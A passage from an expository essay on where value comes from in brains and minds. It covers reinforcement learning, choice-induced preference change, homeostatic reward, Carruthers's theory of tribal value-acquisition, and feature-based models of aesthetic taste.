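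Brain activity that correlates with value doesn't settle the matter either, because many other things also correlate with value. A monkey that expects a large drink pays more attention, becomes more aroused and moves more vigorously. In one study that separated the value of an outcome from its identity, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex followed which outcome was coming rather than how good it was. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex also has other functions. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, pooled 466 experiments and found that the region's central part belongs to both the value network and the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people aren't busy with a task.

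Experimenters can rule out some of these alternatives. In *Economic choices can be made using only stimulus values* (Wunderlich, Rangel and O'Doherty, 2010), people chose between pictures before they knew which movement would obtain each one, so preparation for a particular movement can't account for every value signal. Hayden and Niv reply that the problem will recur, because experimenters infer value from choices and anything that influences choice is therefore bound to correlate with the inferred value.

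Many of the signals also depend on the alternatives. In 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that preferred reward A to B and B to C. Neurons responded weakly to B when the alternative was A and strongly when the alternative was C. Perhaps neurons adjust their limited range of firing rates to the rewards available. Hayden and Niv think it simpler to suppose that the neurons register a preference, which is the result of a comparison. On that account, it remains unclear what the monkey's brain compared.

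Other experimenters have found steadier signals, and people may have both kinds. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making in human frontal cortex* reports recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients as the patients valued snacks. At many sites, activity rose with the value of the current snack, but at some orbitofrontal sites it also depended on the snacks offered before.

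Hayden and Niv propose a better test. If orbitofrontal neurons measure amounts of value, two pictures that each promise a monkey 0.05 ml of juice should together produce the same activity as one picture that promises 0.10 ml, even when the monkey has never seen those two pictures together. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this. In one experiment, researchers could tell from a monkey's orbitofrontal activity whether a picture meant 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml, but the neurons might have been distinguishing four familiar rewards without placing them on a scale.

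Different measures of value also disagree. When people choose between an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40, most choose the $4 bet. But when they price the two bets separately, most put a higher price on the $40 bet. If each bet had one stored value, people's choices and prices should agree. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who did the early work on these reversals, proposed that people construct a preference when they have to express one.

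People can choose between options without giving each one an overall value. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents first, take the cheaper flat if the difference is large, and compare sizes only if it isn't. When experimenters let people uncover facts about their options one at a time, people tend to compare all the options on one feature before turning to the next.

A swarm of bees usually finds a suitable nest site without making even one careful comparison. Possible sites differ in about twenty respects, and each scout assesses only three or four of these, and does so poorly. Scouts that find a good enough site signal its quality to the rest of the swarm, competing to recruit supporters for it. Someone who recorded the signals would find that they correlate with the value of the sites, even though nothing in the swarm had calculated that value.

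Sripada agrees that a person who uses a shortcut does not choose among the options directly by their value. But people use different shortcuts in different situations, and he cites experiments in which the best explanation for people's choice of method was that they had learned how good each method's results were for the time it took. On this view, learned value helps the flat-hunter decide to start with the rent, and she then chooses a flat by its rent, without assigning the better flat an overall value.

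Sripada also replies to an objection about context. Suppose employers are evenly split between Ann, who has the better personality, and Bea, who works harder. If a third candidate very like Ann applies, Ann loses about half her support and Bea loses almost none. Critics say that fixed values can't produce this pattern. Sripada answers with a model in which an employer's attention moves between the candidates' features. Bea gains while the employer thinks about work. Ann and the similar candidate both gain while he thinks about personality, so they split the support that Ann alone would have had. The gains add up on a common scale until one candidate has enough to be chosen. The model explains the pattern and keeps the common scale, but the totals form during the choice, so Ann had no finished value beforehand.

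### Learning what to do without storing what it is worth

Hayden and Niv's main alternative is an agent that adjusts its policy directly, without first working out what each action is worth. Computer scientists call this a policy-gradient method.

Take the woman with the grinder, who can either grind her own beans in the morning or buy a cup on the way to work. She has a tendency to grind, $h_G$, and a tendency to buy, $h_B$, and her chance of grinding is

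$P_G = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(h_G - h_B)}}$

This is the logistic rule from before, with tendencies where the values used to be. After a morning on which she grinds, she adds up the discounted reward that followed, $R$, and changes both tendencies:

$h_G \leftarrow h_G + \alpha R\,(1 - P_G) \qquad h_B \leftarrow h_B - \alpha R\,(1 - P_G)$

After a morning on which she buys, the same rule applies with $G$ and $B$ swapped. The factor $1 - P_G$ makes the change small when she was already almost certain to grind.

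Both tendencies start at 0, so she has a 50% chance of grinding, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. On the first morning she grinds, brews and drinks. With the same rewards and discount as before, $R$ is 8.1. Her tendency to grind rises by 0.1 × 8.1 × 0.5 to 0.405, and her tendency to buy falls to −0.405. Her chance of grinding the next day is now 69%, and she no longer needs to remember $R$.

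On the second morning she happens to buy a cup, which gives her a reward of 6, and her chance of grinding falls back to 49%. Any reward strengthens whatever she has just done, but grinding brings larger rewards, which strengthen it more. Over many mornings she will usually come to grind nearly every day. The gap between her two tendencies keeps widening, and they never settle at 8.1 and 6.

Hayden and Niv give a starker example. If four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, an agent of this kind may end up always taking the third. Its tendencies could then be 0, 0, 1 and 0, which don't show that the fourth action was just as good as the third, or that the second was better than the first.

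Some experiments suggest that people learn in a similar way. Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw (2011) had people choose between two options and then showed them how much each paid. People's behaviour and the error signals in their brains suggested that they were adjusting their preferences for the two options in opposite directions, as the rule for the grinder does, instead of estimating each option's value separately.

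In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015), people learned which of two options won money more often, and which of another two lost money less often. Later they had to choose between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair. They tended to choose the option from the losing pair, though it could only lose them money. They had evidently not stored an absolute value for each option, but they could have stored how good each was compared with its partner, so the result doesn't show that they stored no value at all.

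Some learning may not use reward even as a signal. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues studied mice that had to go left or right depending on a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine tracked how far the mouse's movement differed from the one it usually made after that sound. Such a signal strengthens whatever the animal keeps doing, whether or not it brings reward. Greenstreet and colleagues showed that this signal can't teach a mouse which side is rewarded. The mouse needs the ordinary reward signal to learn that, and the movement signal then turns the successful response into a stable habit.

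Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that policy-gradient methods still rely on value. The woman's rule uses $R$, the whole discounted return. If it used only the immediate reward for grinding, which is 0, her tendency to grind would never rise. The return from one morning is a rough, single-sample estimate of the learned value of grinding. She needs this estimate to learn, and then discards it. Fox and Loewenstein add that this is hard to see in many experiments because choices are rewarded immediately, which makes reward and learned value the same. Because she doesn't keep the estimates, she has to remember a whole morning before she can learn from it, whereas temporal-difference learning needs only two neighbouring steps.

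Sripada similarly argues that every method of learning from reward compares results on a common scale, though some do so when the agent decides and others only when it learns.

This seems right as a description of the methods, but the value that Fox and Loewenstein defend isn't much use to the selection account. The 8.1 existed for one morning, as a measure of what had happened. If a friend later asks the woman whether home-ground coffee is better than the bought kind, she has a strong tendency to grind but no stored value to consult.

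In a widely used design that Hayden and Niv discuss, she would also have a critic, which learns how good a situation is on average. The critic's prediction errors adjust the tendencies of a second part, the actor. She would then have a stored value for being in her kitchen in the morning, but still no separate values for grinding and buying.

Devaluation experiments show that stored tendencies to act cannot explain all behaviour. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less after the food they had earned with it was devalued. A stored tendency to press, like a stored value for pressing, would have kept them pressing as before. Learning without stored values is therefore a more plausible alternative to the habit system's learned values than to goal-directed control.

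### Choosing the worst

Nearly every experiment on value asks people to pick what they like best, so the option they value most is also the one that fits the instructions. Romy Frömer, Carolyn Dean Wolf and Amitai Shenhav separated value from fit with the instructions in *Goal congruency dominates reward value* (2019) by showing people sets of consumer goods and asking them to choose the best on some trials and the worst on others.

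People normally decide faster when all the options are good, and researchers had taken this as an effect of reward. But when people had to pick the worst option, they decided faster when all the options were bad. Most of the brain activity that would normally be interpreted as a value signal also reversed, tracking how well the options fitted the task. Other activity still tracked how rewarding the options were.

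Where people look also depends on the choice they are asked to make. People tend to look longer at the snack they are about to choose when they are picking the one they prefer. Pradyumna Sepulveda and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who have to pick the snack they like less look longer at the worse one. Longer looking therefore may not mean that attention makes a snack more valuable.

A defender of the second premise can say that people find it rewarding to do what a task requires, so the worst toaster briefly becomes the most valuable one to point at. That may be so, but then the value that guides their selection is not the value they put on the toaster. A woman who picks out the worst of four toasters uses her opinion of them, and picking one doesn't change that opinion. This means that a brain can keep a stable judgement of a thing's quality separate from the changing quantity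 that determines what to do about it, but also that some of the scanning evidence for the common scale may reflect how well an option fits the task.

### When choosing changes value

Making a choice can also change how much people value the options. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household goods such as a toaster and a coffee maker, and then let each choose one of two goods to keep. When they rated everything again, their ratings had risen for the chosen item and fallen for the rejected one, especially if the two had been rated similarly at first. Brehm explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. In his account, the good points of a rejected toaster conflict with having turned it down, so people reduce the discomfort by thinking less of the toaster.

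Psychologists repeated the experiment in many forms for half a century. Then Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) pointed out that it would produce the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman really likes the toaster at 6 and the lamp at 5, but ratings are imprecise and she happens to give both a 6 the first time. She chooses the toaster because she already prefers it, though her first ratings didn't show this. When she rates the lamp again, she will probably give it something nearer 5, and it will look as if rejecting the lamp made her like it less.

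Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate the goods twice before choosing. The gap in ratings between the items they later chose and the ones they rejected widened from the first rating to the second. The choice couldn't have caused this, because people made it after both ratings.

Researchers can allow for the problem by measuring the gap that remains when the choice comes last and subtracting it. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) avoided it more directly. They told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and had them pick one. No names appeared, so the choice couldn't reveal any preference. After being told which destination they had "chosen", people rated it higher than before, but not when a computer had made the choice. In 2021, Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman pooled the studies that avoid Chen and Risen's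 objection and found a moderate effect, so choosing does change preferences, though by less than the older experiments had suggested.

People can even come to prefer a thing without choosing it. Tom Schonberg and colleagues (2014) used an auction to measure what people would pay for a range of snacks. They then showed people pictures of the snacks one at a time and had them press a button as fast as they could whenever a tone accompanied a picture. Pressing earned no reward, and the tone gave no information about the snack. Afterwards, people chose between two snacks on which they had placed similar bids, only one of which had appeared with the tone. When they had liked both from the start, they chose the one with the tone about 60% of the time, and the effect was still there two months later. Experimenters call the procedure cue-approach training and suspect that it works by drawing attention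 to the snack at the moment of responding.

These results worry Hayden and Niv for two reasons. First, activity in the brain's value areas changes along with the preference even though the snack has gained no economic worth, so the activity seems to follow preference and not worth. Second, a defender of the value account can say that the snack's value really has changed, and Hayden and Niv argue that there is no independent standard for checking this. If every shift in choice counts as a shift in value, then value explains nothing that the choices and the training don't already explain.

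These results don't reverse the second premise, however. Schonberg had to pair snacks that people had earlier bid similar amounts for, because otherwise the bids would have predicted most of the choices and hidden the effect of the training. Brehm's effect was also largest when the goods started out close in value. People choose largely according to what they already value, and choosing or responding to an item then changes its value slightly, which may decide the next close choice.

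### How much of the second premise remains

The premise is defensible if it claims only that brains learn from reward, that they often estimate how good things are, and that these estimates are among the causes of behaviour. Devaluation experiments support that much in rats, and Lebreton's experiment with pictures suggests that people make such estimates even when they have nothing to decide. But brains don't always look up the value of each option and take the highest. Habits, shortcuts and the demands of a task settle many choices, and sometimes the value forms only as the person decides.

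This may be a smaller problem for the selection account than for economics. An economist needs to know how much better one coffee is than another to predict what a person would give up for it. Someone who says that the filter coffee is better than the milky one has only ranked them, and she could do that without cardinal values in her brain. It is harder to see how someone whose brain registered only comparisons could judge a coffee good when there is no other coffee in view. She would have to compare it with others she remembers.

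The experimenter in the café should also take the woman's bids first, then ask her which coffee is better, and only then let her order. If she orders before he measures what each coffee is worth to her, choosing a coffee may already have raised its value to her.

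## Where value starts: bodily needs, goals and other people's verdicts

The woman with the grinder can learn the value of grinding and brewing only because drinking the coffee gives her a reward of 10. Neither temporal-difference learning nor a policy-gradient method explains why drinking it is rewarding at all.

In a video game, a programmer decides what earns points. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, observe that an animal gets no such score. It can sense an apple's colour, smell and taste, but it has no separate sense for how good the apple is, so its brain has to work out the reward from what it senses. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox. The selection account has the same gap, because if nothing were rewarding to begin with, every learned value would stay at 0, and people would have nothing from which to build a judgement of quality.

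Juechems and Summerfield accept that evolution determined what counts as reward where basic needs are concerned. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, signals needs such as hunger and fatigue to the reward system, including its dopamine neurons. But they doubt that this explanation goes far enough. A hamburger is worth less to someone who has just eaten, which one could explain by treating her full stomach as part of her surroundings. The hamburger is also worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and to a committed vegetarian, whose moral conviction is hard to treat in the same way.

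### Reward as the relief of a need

The body keeps many quantities, such as its water and its temperature, close to a preferred level, or set point. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed that an event is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points. They called the theory homeostatic reinforcement learning. For water alone, the reward is

$r = |x^* - x_{\text{before}}| - |x^* - x_{\text{after}}|$

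where $x^*$ is the set point and the other two terms are the body's water level before and after the event.

If the set point is 100 and a drink adds 20, an animal at 70 starts 30 short. The drink takes it to 90, which is 10 short, so the reward is 30 − 10 = 20. At 95, the same drink takes the animal from 5 short to 115, which is 15 too much, so the reward is 5 − 15 = −10 and the drink is a punishment. At 90, the drink takes it from 10 below the set point to 10 above, so the reward is 0.

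On this definition, an animal can't gain overall by making itself thirsty. If its level falls from 100 to 70, it loses 30, and drinking back to 100 regains only 30. Because the gain comes later, discounting shrinks it, so the animal ends up worse off than if it had stayed at 100. Keramati and Gutkin proved more generally that an animal seeking such rewards will also keep its body stable.

Most animals have several needs at once. For two needs, the theory can use the straight-line distance on a graph with water on one axis and food on the other. An animal that is 30 units short of each is √(30² + 30²), or about 42.4, away from where it should be. Drinking 10 units of water reduces the distance to 36.1, a reward of 6.4. A second drink of 10 gives a reward of 4.4, and a third only 1.6, because by then hunger makes up nearly all of the distance. Economists call this pattern diminishing marginal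 utility. The animal also gets a larger reward from 10 units each of food and water (14.1) than from 20 units of water (10.8).

Juechems and Summerfield present this as different from a common scale of value, since the brain would track each need separately and attend to the greatest. But the distance is a single number, so the brain still uses a common scale when it calculates a reward. The calculation also assumes that being 10 short of food is as bad as being 10 short of water. Something has to set the relative weight of each need, though evolution could have done this for food and water.

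The rats that rushed to the salt lever, once drugs had made them crave salt, behaved as this theory predicts. Other rats were slower to adjust. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. As long as the lever delivered nothing, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only once pressing brought food again and they ate it while full. Apparently they had to eat the food in that state to learn that it was worth less to them. The salt lever may have triggered a Pavlovian approach, which depends on the body's current state, whereas Balleine's rats relied on what they remembered of the food. If so, a need can immediately change how rewarding it is to eat but take longer to change how rewarding the animal expects eating to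 be.

The theory doesn't easily explain eating and drinking that meet no need. Juechems and Summerfield report that animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and that hungry animals drink saccharin solution, which doesn't nourish them. Keramati and Gutkin can explain the saccharin. A drink takes minutes to reach the blood, so they suppose that the brain estimates its benefit from its taste, and sweetness normally means sugar. It is harder to explain why a diner who knows she is full takes another bite of dessert. Juechems and Summerfield concede that people do some things because they like them, whatever their needs.

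Evolution has probably also made some things rewarding even though they don't correct a shortage in the body. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children seek company and shared attention in every culture researchers have studied, and that novelty and surprise often motivate them even when they gain nothing else.

### Goals as set points

Juechems and Summerfield propose that people acquire further set points by adopting goals. A schoolgirl choosing what to do with her life by expected reward would have to search through an impossible number of futures. They suggest that she instead settles on becoming a lawyer and measures her progress towards that goal. Passing an exam rewards her because it brings her closer to law school, much as a drink rewards a thirsty animal. On this view, she feels satisfied when she reaches a goal, frustrated when something blocks it, and disappointed when she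 gives it up.

Juechems and colleagues tested part of this idea by having people manage a virtual zoo. On each trial, players chose between an offer of lions and an offer of elephants. The zoo's earnings depended on the number of whichever animal it had fewer of. A zoo with two lions and six elephants earned 2 units, so another elephant would have added nothing. Players' choices depended on both how many animals were on offer and which animal they were short of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice restored the balance, independently of how many animals the zoo held. But because balance earned money, the experiment can't show that people found it rewarding in itself.

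Samuel McDougle and colleagues (2022) found that an arbitrary image could act as a reward because it matched a goal. In one condition of their experiment, people used points to learn which choices were good. In another, they used abstract images, one of which the experimenters had named as the target. The images were new each time, so none of them could have become valuable through earlier rewards. People still learned from them, and the brain's reward circuits responded to a target image much as they did to points.

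It may not have been rewarding for its own sake, however. In a footnote about laboratory tasks in general, Rigoli points out that participants who succeed may not care about the success itself. They may want to feel capable, avoid boredom, follow instructions or win the experimenter's admiration. Any of these motives could explain why a target image pleased them. An experimenter could remove the last one by convincing participants that nobody would see their results, but could not easily stop them from wanting to feel capable.

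Evidence from outside the laboratory is no clearer. Juechems and Summerfield cite a 1997 study by Colin Camerer and colleagues, who concluded that New York taxi drivers stopped work once they had earned a fixed amount, even on days when fares were plentiful. That would suggest a set point for money, but the economist Henry Farber later analysed drivers' records and found that the decision to stop depended mainly on how many hours they had worked.

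Defining reward as progress towards a goal also risks circularity. If the schoolgirl chose law because it promised reward, her choice of goal depended on her already having one. Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how people set their goals, though they suspect the process is partly arbitrary. Some goals may serve simpler ones. The schoolgirl might want to be a lawyer to be secure, and want to be secure to stay fed and warm. Friends and advertisers suggest other goals.

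Rigoli offers a way out of the circle. In an experiment by John Parkinson and colleagues (2005), rats learned that a cue meant sugar. The experimenters then made the sugar repellent by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness, but the rats still worked a lever that produced only the cue. They can't have been working for sugar, so they had come to want the cue for itself. Rigoli suggests that a child might similarly start going to religious services for her parents' approval and come to care about the services themselves. Her brain might then generalise from several such cases until she cares about respecting tradition. He calls this last step speculative, but an explanation of most adult goals would need it.

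### Believing that a thing is good

People also come to enjoy things because others think well of them. The best-known demonstration is a wine experiment that Hilke Plassmann and colleagues published in 2008. Twenty people lay in a scanner and sipped what they believed were five Cabernet Sauvignons, priced at $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle, but there were only three wines. The experimenters also served the real $5 wine as the $45 one, and the real $90 wine as the $10 one. People rated each of these two wines as more pleasant when they thought it cost more, and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex was also higher. Price made no difference to activity in the areas that handle basic taste. When the same people tasted the wines weeks later without prices, the differences in their ratings disappeared.

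Someone might praise an expensive wine merely to seem knowledgeable. The scans make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, since activity in the brain's value areas can also reflect how well an option fits a task. The later tasting confirms that the price made the difference, but it can't show whether a price has lasting effects, because each of the two wines had been presented at both a high price and a low one.

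Christoph Werner and colleagues (2021) ran a field test in which 140 people tasted three red wines, shown with the true price, a false price or no price. Quadrupling the stated price of the cheapest wine made people find it more pleasant, but cutting the stated price of the most expensive wine to a quarter did not reduce their enjoyment. False prices did not change how intense the wines tasted. So price also affects enjoyment outside the brain scanner, but at least for wine, beliefs seem to raise enjoyment more easily than they lower it.

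In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes that such effects come from a general mechanism that humans evolved. Through it, believing that something is good or bad makes them feel that it is. Unlike the expectation in a prediction error, a drinker's belief about a wine changes the taste directly, and can give the wine a value before she has tried it.

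Carruthers's reasons are mostly evolutionary. Until about 10,000 years ago, people lived in tribes of around 1,000 adults, who mostly had the same tastes in food, music and dress and followed the same rules. Neighbouring tribes could differ widely. Someone who didn't share her tribe's values risked ridicule and exile, and if she merely pretended to share them, others would probably notice. Learning them by trial and error would have been slow and, with poisonous plants, dangerous. Believing what others said and feeling accordingly would have been much quicker.

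The drawback of this solution is that a false belief can make a bad thing feel good. Beliefs have little influence on what people see, presumably because an animal needs to see what is there. Carruthers argues in *On Valence* that the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling represents how good or bad its object is for the animal. If so, beliefs should have little influence on pleasure either. His explanation in *Innateness in Mind* for why they influence it anyway is that an individual often can't tell from her own experience how good a thing is. A nourishing food may taste unpleasant at first, and the benefits of a custom may take years to appear. A tribe's opinion draws on many more trials than one person could make.

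One experiment with children fits this proposal especially well. Tessa Charlesworth and colleagues (2020) told children that one imaginary group was good and another bad, using sentences such as "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad". The children acquired matching attitudes, which the experimenters measured indirectly. Repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not have this effect, even though learning by association ought to be the more basic process.

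If Carruthers is right, the selection account has the order partly backwards. In its fourth premise, judgements of quality come from learned values, but in his mechanism the belief that a thing is good comes first and produces the value. A defender can reply that the belief came from other people, who formed it by tasting the food or living with the custom. Valuation would then still come first, but in other people, perhaps several generations back. The woman in the café might call the filter coffee better because a friend said it was, without her own valuation system having produced that verdict, and begin to enjoy it more as a result.

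### Making a norm one's own

Carruthers applies the same idea to norms, the rules about what one must and must not do. A child has to learn her group's rules and also internalise them, which means coming to value compliance for its own sake. Young children pick up rules quickly and protest when others break them. Carruthers thinks this happens too fast and too reliably for rewards and punishments to have taught them the motive. He suggests that a child who believes an act is forbidden thereby believes that doing it would be bad, and that this belief makes the act feel bad. Later, other people's approval and disapproval strengthen the feeling.

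A child who takes the first step, from "they forbid it" to "it is bad", has already accepted the tribe's verdict. An anthropologist can know exactly what the tribe forbids and feel no reluctance to do it. She believes only that the tribe forbids the act, whereas the child believes that the act is forbidden, which implies that doing it would be bad. Carruthers's mechanism would explain how the verdict comes to be backed by feeling, but not why the child accepted it.

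Psychologists also disagree about what children inherit. Carruthers assumes that the mechanism is innate. Heyes defends her proposal for a new way to define and investigate norm psychology in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*. In her original article, she argued that people need no inherited faculty for norms because they can build one from general learning processes and what their culture teaches them. On her view, how quickly children pick up rules may depend a good deal on how much adults talk about them.

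### From five effects to one mechanism

Carruthers's boldest claim is that one mechanism produces all these effects and others. He considers five kinds: the effect of expectations on enjoyment, the internalisation of norms, people's immediate favour towards a group they have joined at random, changes in preference caused by making a choice, and the placebo effect, in which a patient feels better because she believes she has received medicine.

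Carruthers grants that each of the first three would have been useful to our ancestors, so each could have evolved separately. His argument depends on the other two. He sees no advantage in coming to prefer one of two equally good things just because one has picked it. He also sees none in feeling less pain from a twisted ankle because a trusted person has provided a pill, since the patient may walk on the ankle too soon. If neither effect is useful in itself, each is probably a by-product of something more general, and a broad mechanism for acquiring the tribe's values could produce both. After choosing, people would infer from their own behaviour that the chosen thing was better, and this belief would change how they felt about it. Carruthers says nobody has yet tested this explanation.

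Other researchers have suggested uses for the placebo effect. Pete Trimmer and colleagues (2013) point out that fighting an illness takes energy, so the body may do better to hold back until there are signs that help or food is coming. Leander Steinkopf (2015) regards pain partly as a signal for help, which can fade once help arrives. Carruthers objects that the body could adjust its immune response, or a patient could stop groaning, without the pain itself feeling any less bad. This is a fair objection to both theories as they stand, but failing to find a use for something is weak evidence that it has none, and his argument relies on this kind of evidence twice.

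He may also overestimate how much there is to explain. He cites an analysis in which depressed patients on placebos improved by 40% or more, but some of them would have recovered without any pill. It is fairer to compare them with patients who receive no treatment. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche (2010) pooled about 200 trials that made this comparison possible and found that placebos had modest average effects on pain and nausea and no important effects on illness in general.

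Attention could instead explain the choice effect. Schonberg and Katz suggest in *A Neural Pathway for Nonreinforced Preference Change* that selective attention can change preferences without any reward. Cue-approach training, in which a tone made snacks more attractive, may be an example. Carruthers could answer that people notice themselves responding to a snack and conclude that they like it. If so, the effect should be smaller in people who know that the experimenter assigned the tones at random, whereas an effect of attention should remain. Capuchin monkeys, which have no tribal values to acquire, also behave as if they prefer what they have already chosen. Carruthers suggests that they follow a simple foraging rule, such as avoiding whatever they rejected before, without valuing it any less.

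Evidence from the brain is consistent with a single mechanism but doesn't show that there is only one. Expectations about products and pain relief both seem to act through the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum. Carruthers acknowledges that these regions could contain separate small circuits for different kinds of value. He also allows that several mechanisms might have evolved at different times and merged later. Allowing for this makes his hypothesis more plausible but also harder to test.

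Comparing individuals could better test whether one mechanism is at work. If it is, people whose enjoyment of wine depends heavily on its price should also get more relief from placebos and change their preferences more after choosing. Drugs that block the brain's opioids can reduce placebo pain relief. If they left the effect of price on wine enjoyment unchanged, the two effects would have to differ in at least part of their chemistry. So far, there is much stronger evidence that beliefs can change enjoyment than that they always do so in the same way.

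### Rivals or layers

Haas treats evolved rewards and self-set goals as complementary, and other people's verdicts are compatible with both. A woman may value a cup of coffee because she is thirsty, because she wants to finish her work by noon, and because a friend has told her that the beans are excellent. An experimenter could remove these sources one at a time by giving her water, cancelling the deadline, or revealing that the friend had made it up. If she valued the coffee less each time, all three sources had contributed to its value.

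The theories do differ on how one source of value gives rise to another. Carruthers and Rigoli both expect a child to take over the values of the adults around her. Carruthers thinks she does so by coming to believe that a thing is good. Rigoli proposes that she can also adopt an aim directly, by watching someone pursue it. He cites Albert Bandura's 1961 experiments, in which children who had seen an adult attack a doll later attacked it themselves, though nobody had rewarded the adult. He suggests that the children had adopted the adult's aim. But he also describes a study in which people who read about someone trying to earn money pursued money more only if they already cared about it. To separate the two proposals, an experimenter could show one group of children an adult who works hard for a token but never praises it, and another group an adult who praises the token but makes no effort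 to get it.

Sources of value that arise earlier in life do not always outweigh those that arise later. Bodily needs come first, and a person acquires most of her goals and norms later, partly by building on those needs. Yet someone who goes hungry rather than eat a forbidden food puts a norm above a need. Homeostatic reinforcement learning could represent this by giving the norm its own dimension and a large weight in the distance from the setpoint. But the outside world does not supply these weights, just as it does not supply the rewards. Evolution may have set how much food is worth relative to water, but it is very unlikely to have set how much hunger a particular food taboo is worth, since taboos differ between tribes.

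## How a new object or experience gets its value

A woman sees a painting for the first time and likes it within a few seconds, though it meets no bodily need, serves none of her goals and has no price or famous name attached. The temporal-difference rule updates the value of a state only after the agent has been in it, so under this rule the painting should still be worth 0 to her. In *From decisions to aesthetic values in cognitive neuroscience*, Sepúlveda infers that people must construct some values on the spot, and adds that neuroscientists know much more about how a brain updates values than about how it first assigns them.

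### Adding up features

Her brain could value a new painting if it stored values for the features that paintings share. On this account, it measures the painting on each feature, multiplies each measurement by a weight, and adds up the results:

$v_i = \sum_j w_j f_{ij}$

Here $f_{ij}$ is how much of feature $j$ painting $i$ has, and $w_j$ is how much that feature counts for the viewer. The features are the same for everyone, but the weights differ from person to person. A negative weight means the feature counts against a painting.

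Suppose Mira and Tom are looking at a harbour scene and a cubist picture of a guitarist. The table gives three features on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Recognisable objects | Movement | Colour contrast | Value to Mira | Value to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.25 |
| Guitarist | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.35 |
| Mira's weights | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | | |
| Tom's weights | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | | |

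Mira's value for the harbour is 2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.3. She prefers the harbour and Tom prefers the guitarist, although they see the same features in each painting. A third painting, with features of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, would be worth 1.7 to each of them at first sight.

The weights could come from past reward. Computer scientists often use the same sum in reinforcement learning when there are too many states to store a value for each. The prediction error then changes each weight in proportion to how much of its feature was present. Say Mira expects 1.6 from the guitarist but looking at it gives her 2.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, her weights rise to 2.03, 0.58 and 1.06. The harbour is now worth about 2.37 to her, though she hasn't looked at it again.

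So people's ability to value new things shows that brains don't store a separate value for every object, but it doesn't refute the second premise of the selection account. This explanation assumes that looking at a painting can be rewarding, but doesn't account for why. *A Theoretical Framework for How We Learn Aesthetic Values* (2020) proposes that reinforcement learning explains much of people's taste, and that evolution may have supplied some of the starting points, such as a preference for symmetry. Sepúlveda regards the origin of each person's weights as an open question.

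### Predicting what people will like

In *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration* (2020), Iigaya, Yi and colleagues tested the feature account in John O'Doherty's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. Seven people in the laboratory rated how much they liked each of 1,001 paintings on a four-point scale, and another 1,359 people rated about 60 each online. The paintings included impressionist, cubist and abstract works.

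A computer measured low-level features, such as contrast in hue and the size of the largest patch. Thirteen people with experience of art rated four high-level features: how concrete or abstract each painting was, how still or dynamic, how warm or cold, and whether its mood was positive or negative. People can like a painting with a negative mood, and many admire Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. The researchers discarded the features that didn't help to predict how much people liked a painting, which left nine low-level and four high-level ones.

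Iigaya and colleagues fitted the weights to some of the ratings and used them to predict the rest. The predictions beat chance for all seven people in the laboratory, even when the weights came from the other six or from the online raters. The predictions were somewhat less accurate without the high-level features. The method also worked within a single style, so a preference for impressionism over cubism, for example, can't fully explain its success. The researchers then had 382 new people rate 716 photographs. Weights fitted to photographs predicted ratings of paintings, and vice versa.

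The predictions beat chance, but their correlation with people's actual ratings of the photographs was no higher than about 0.4, so the features accounted for at most about a sixth of the variation. In Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art*, O'Doherty says that some of each person's taste remains unexplained and suggests that it may depend on a painting's meaning or on the viewer's past.

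People also weighted the features differently. About 78% of the online raters seemed to prefer scenery and impressionism, 15% preferred abstract art and fields of colour, and 7% strongly liked dynamic pictures such as cubist ones. In *Preserved Aesthetic Judgements in Parkinson's Disease* (2026), knowing who the rater was improved the predictions more than any feature of the paintings did.

Researchers can predict ratings much better if they include richer features. *Prediction of beauty and liking ratings for abstract and representational paintings* (2018) reports a model that accounts for 80% of the variation in how much people liked representational paintings, using predictors that include how meaningful and how emotional people found each one. But someone who calls a painting meaningful may already be praising it. If so, the model predicts one evaluation partly from another, and a defender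 of the selection account would still have to explain why people found the painting meaningful.

Fixed weights are also too simple. According to *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* (2020), the same visual feature can make people like things in one category more and things in another less. A brain could use separate weights for each category, but it would then have to recognise a thing's category before valuing it. This counts against Pirsig's claim that people register good and bad before they sort their experience into objects.

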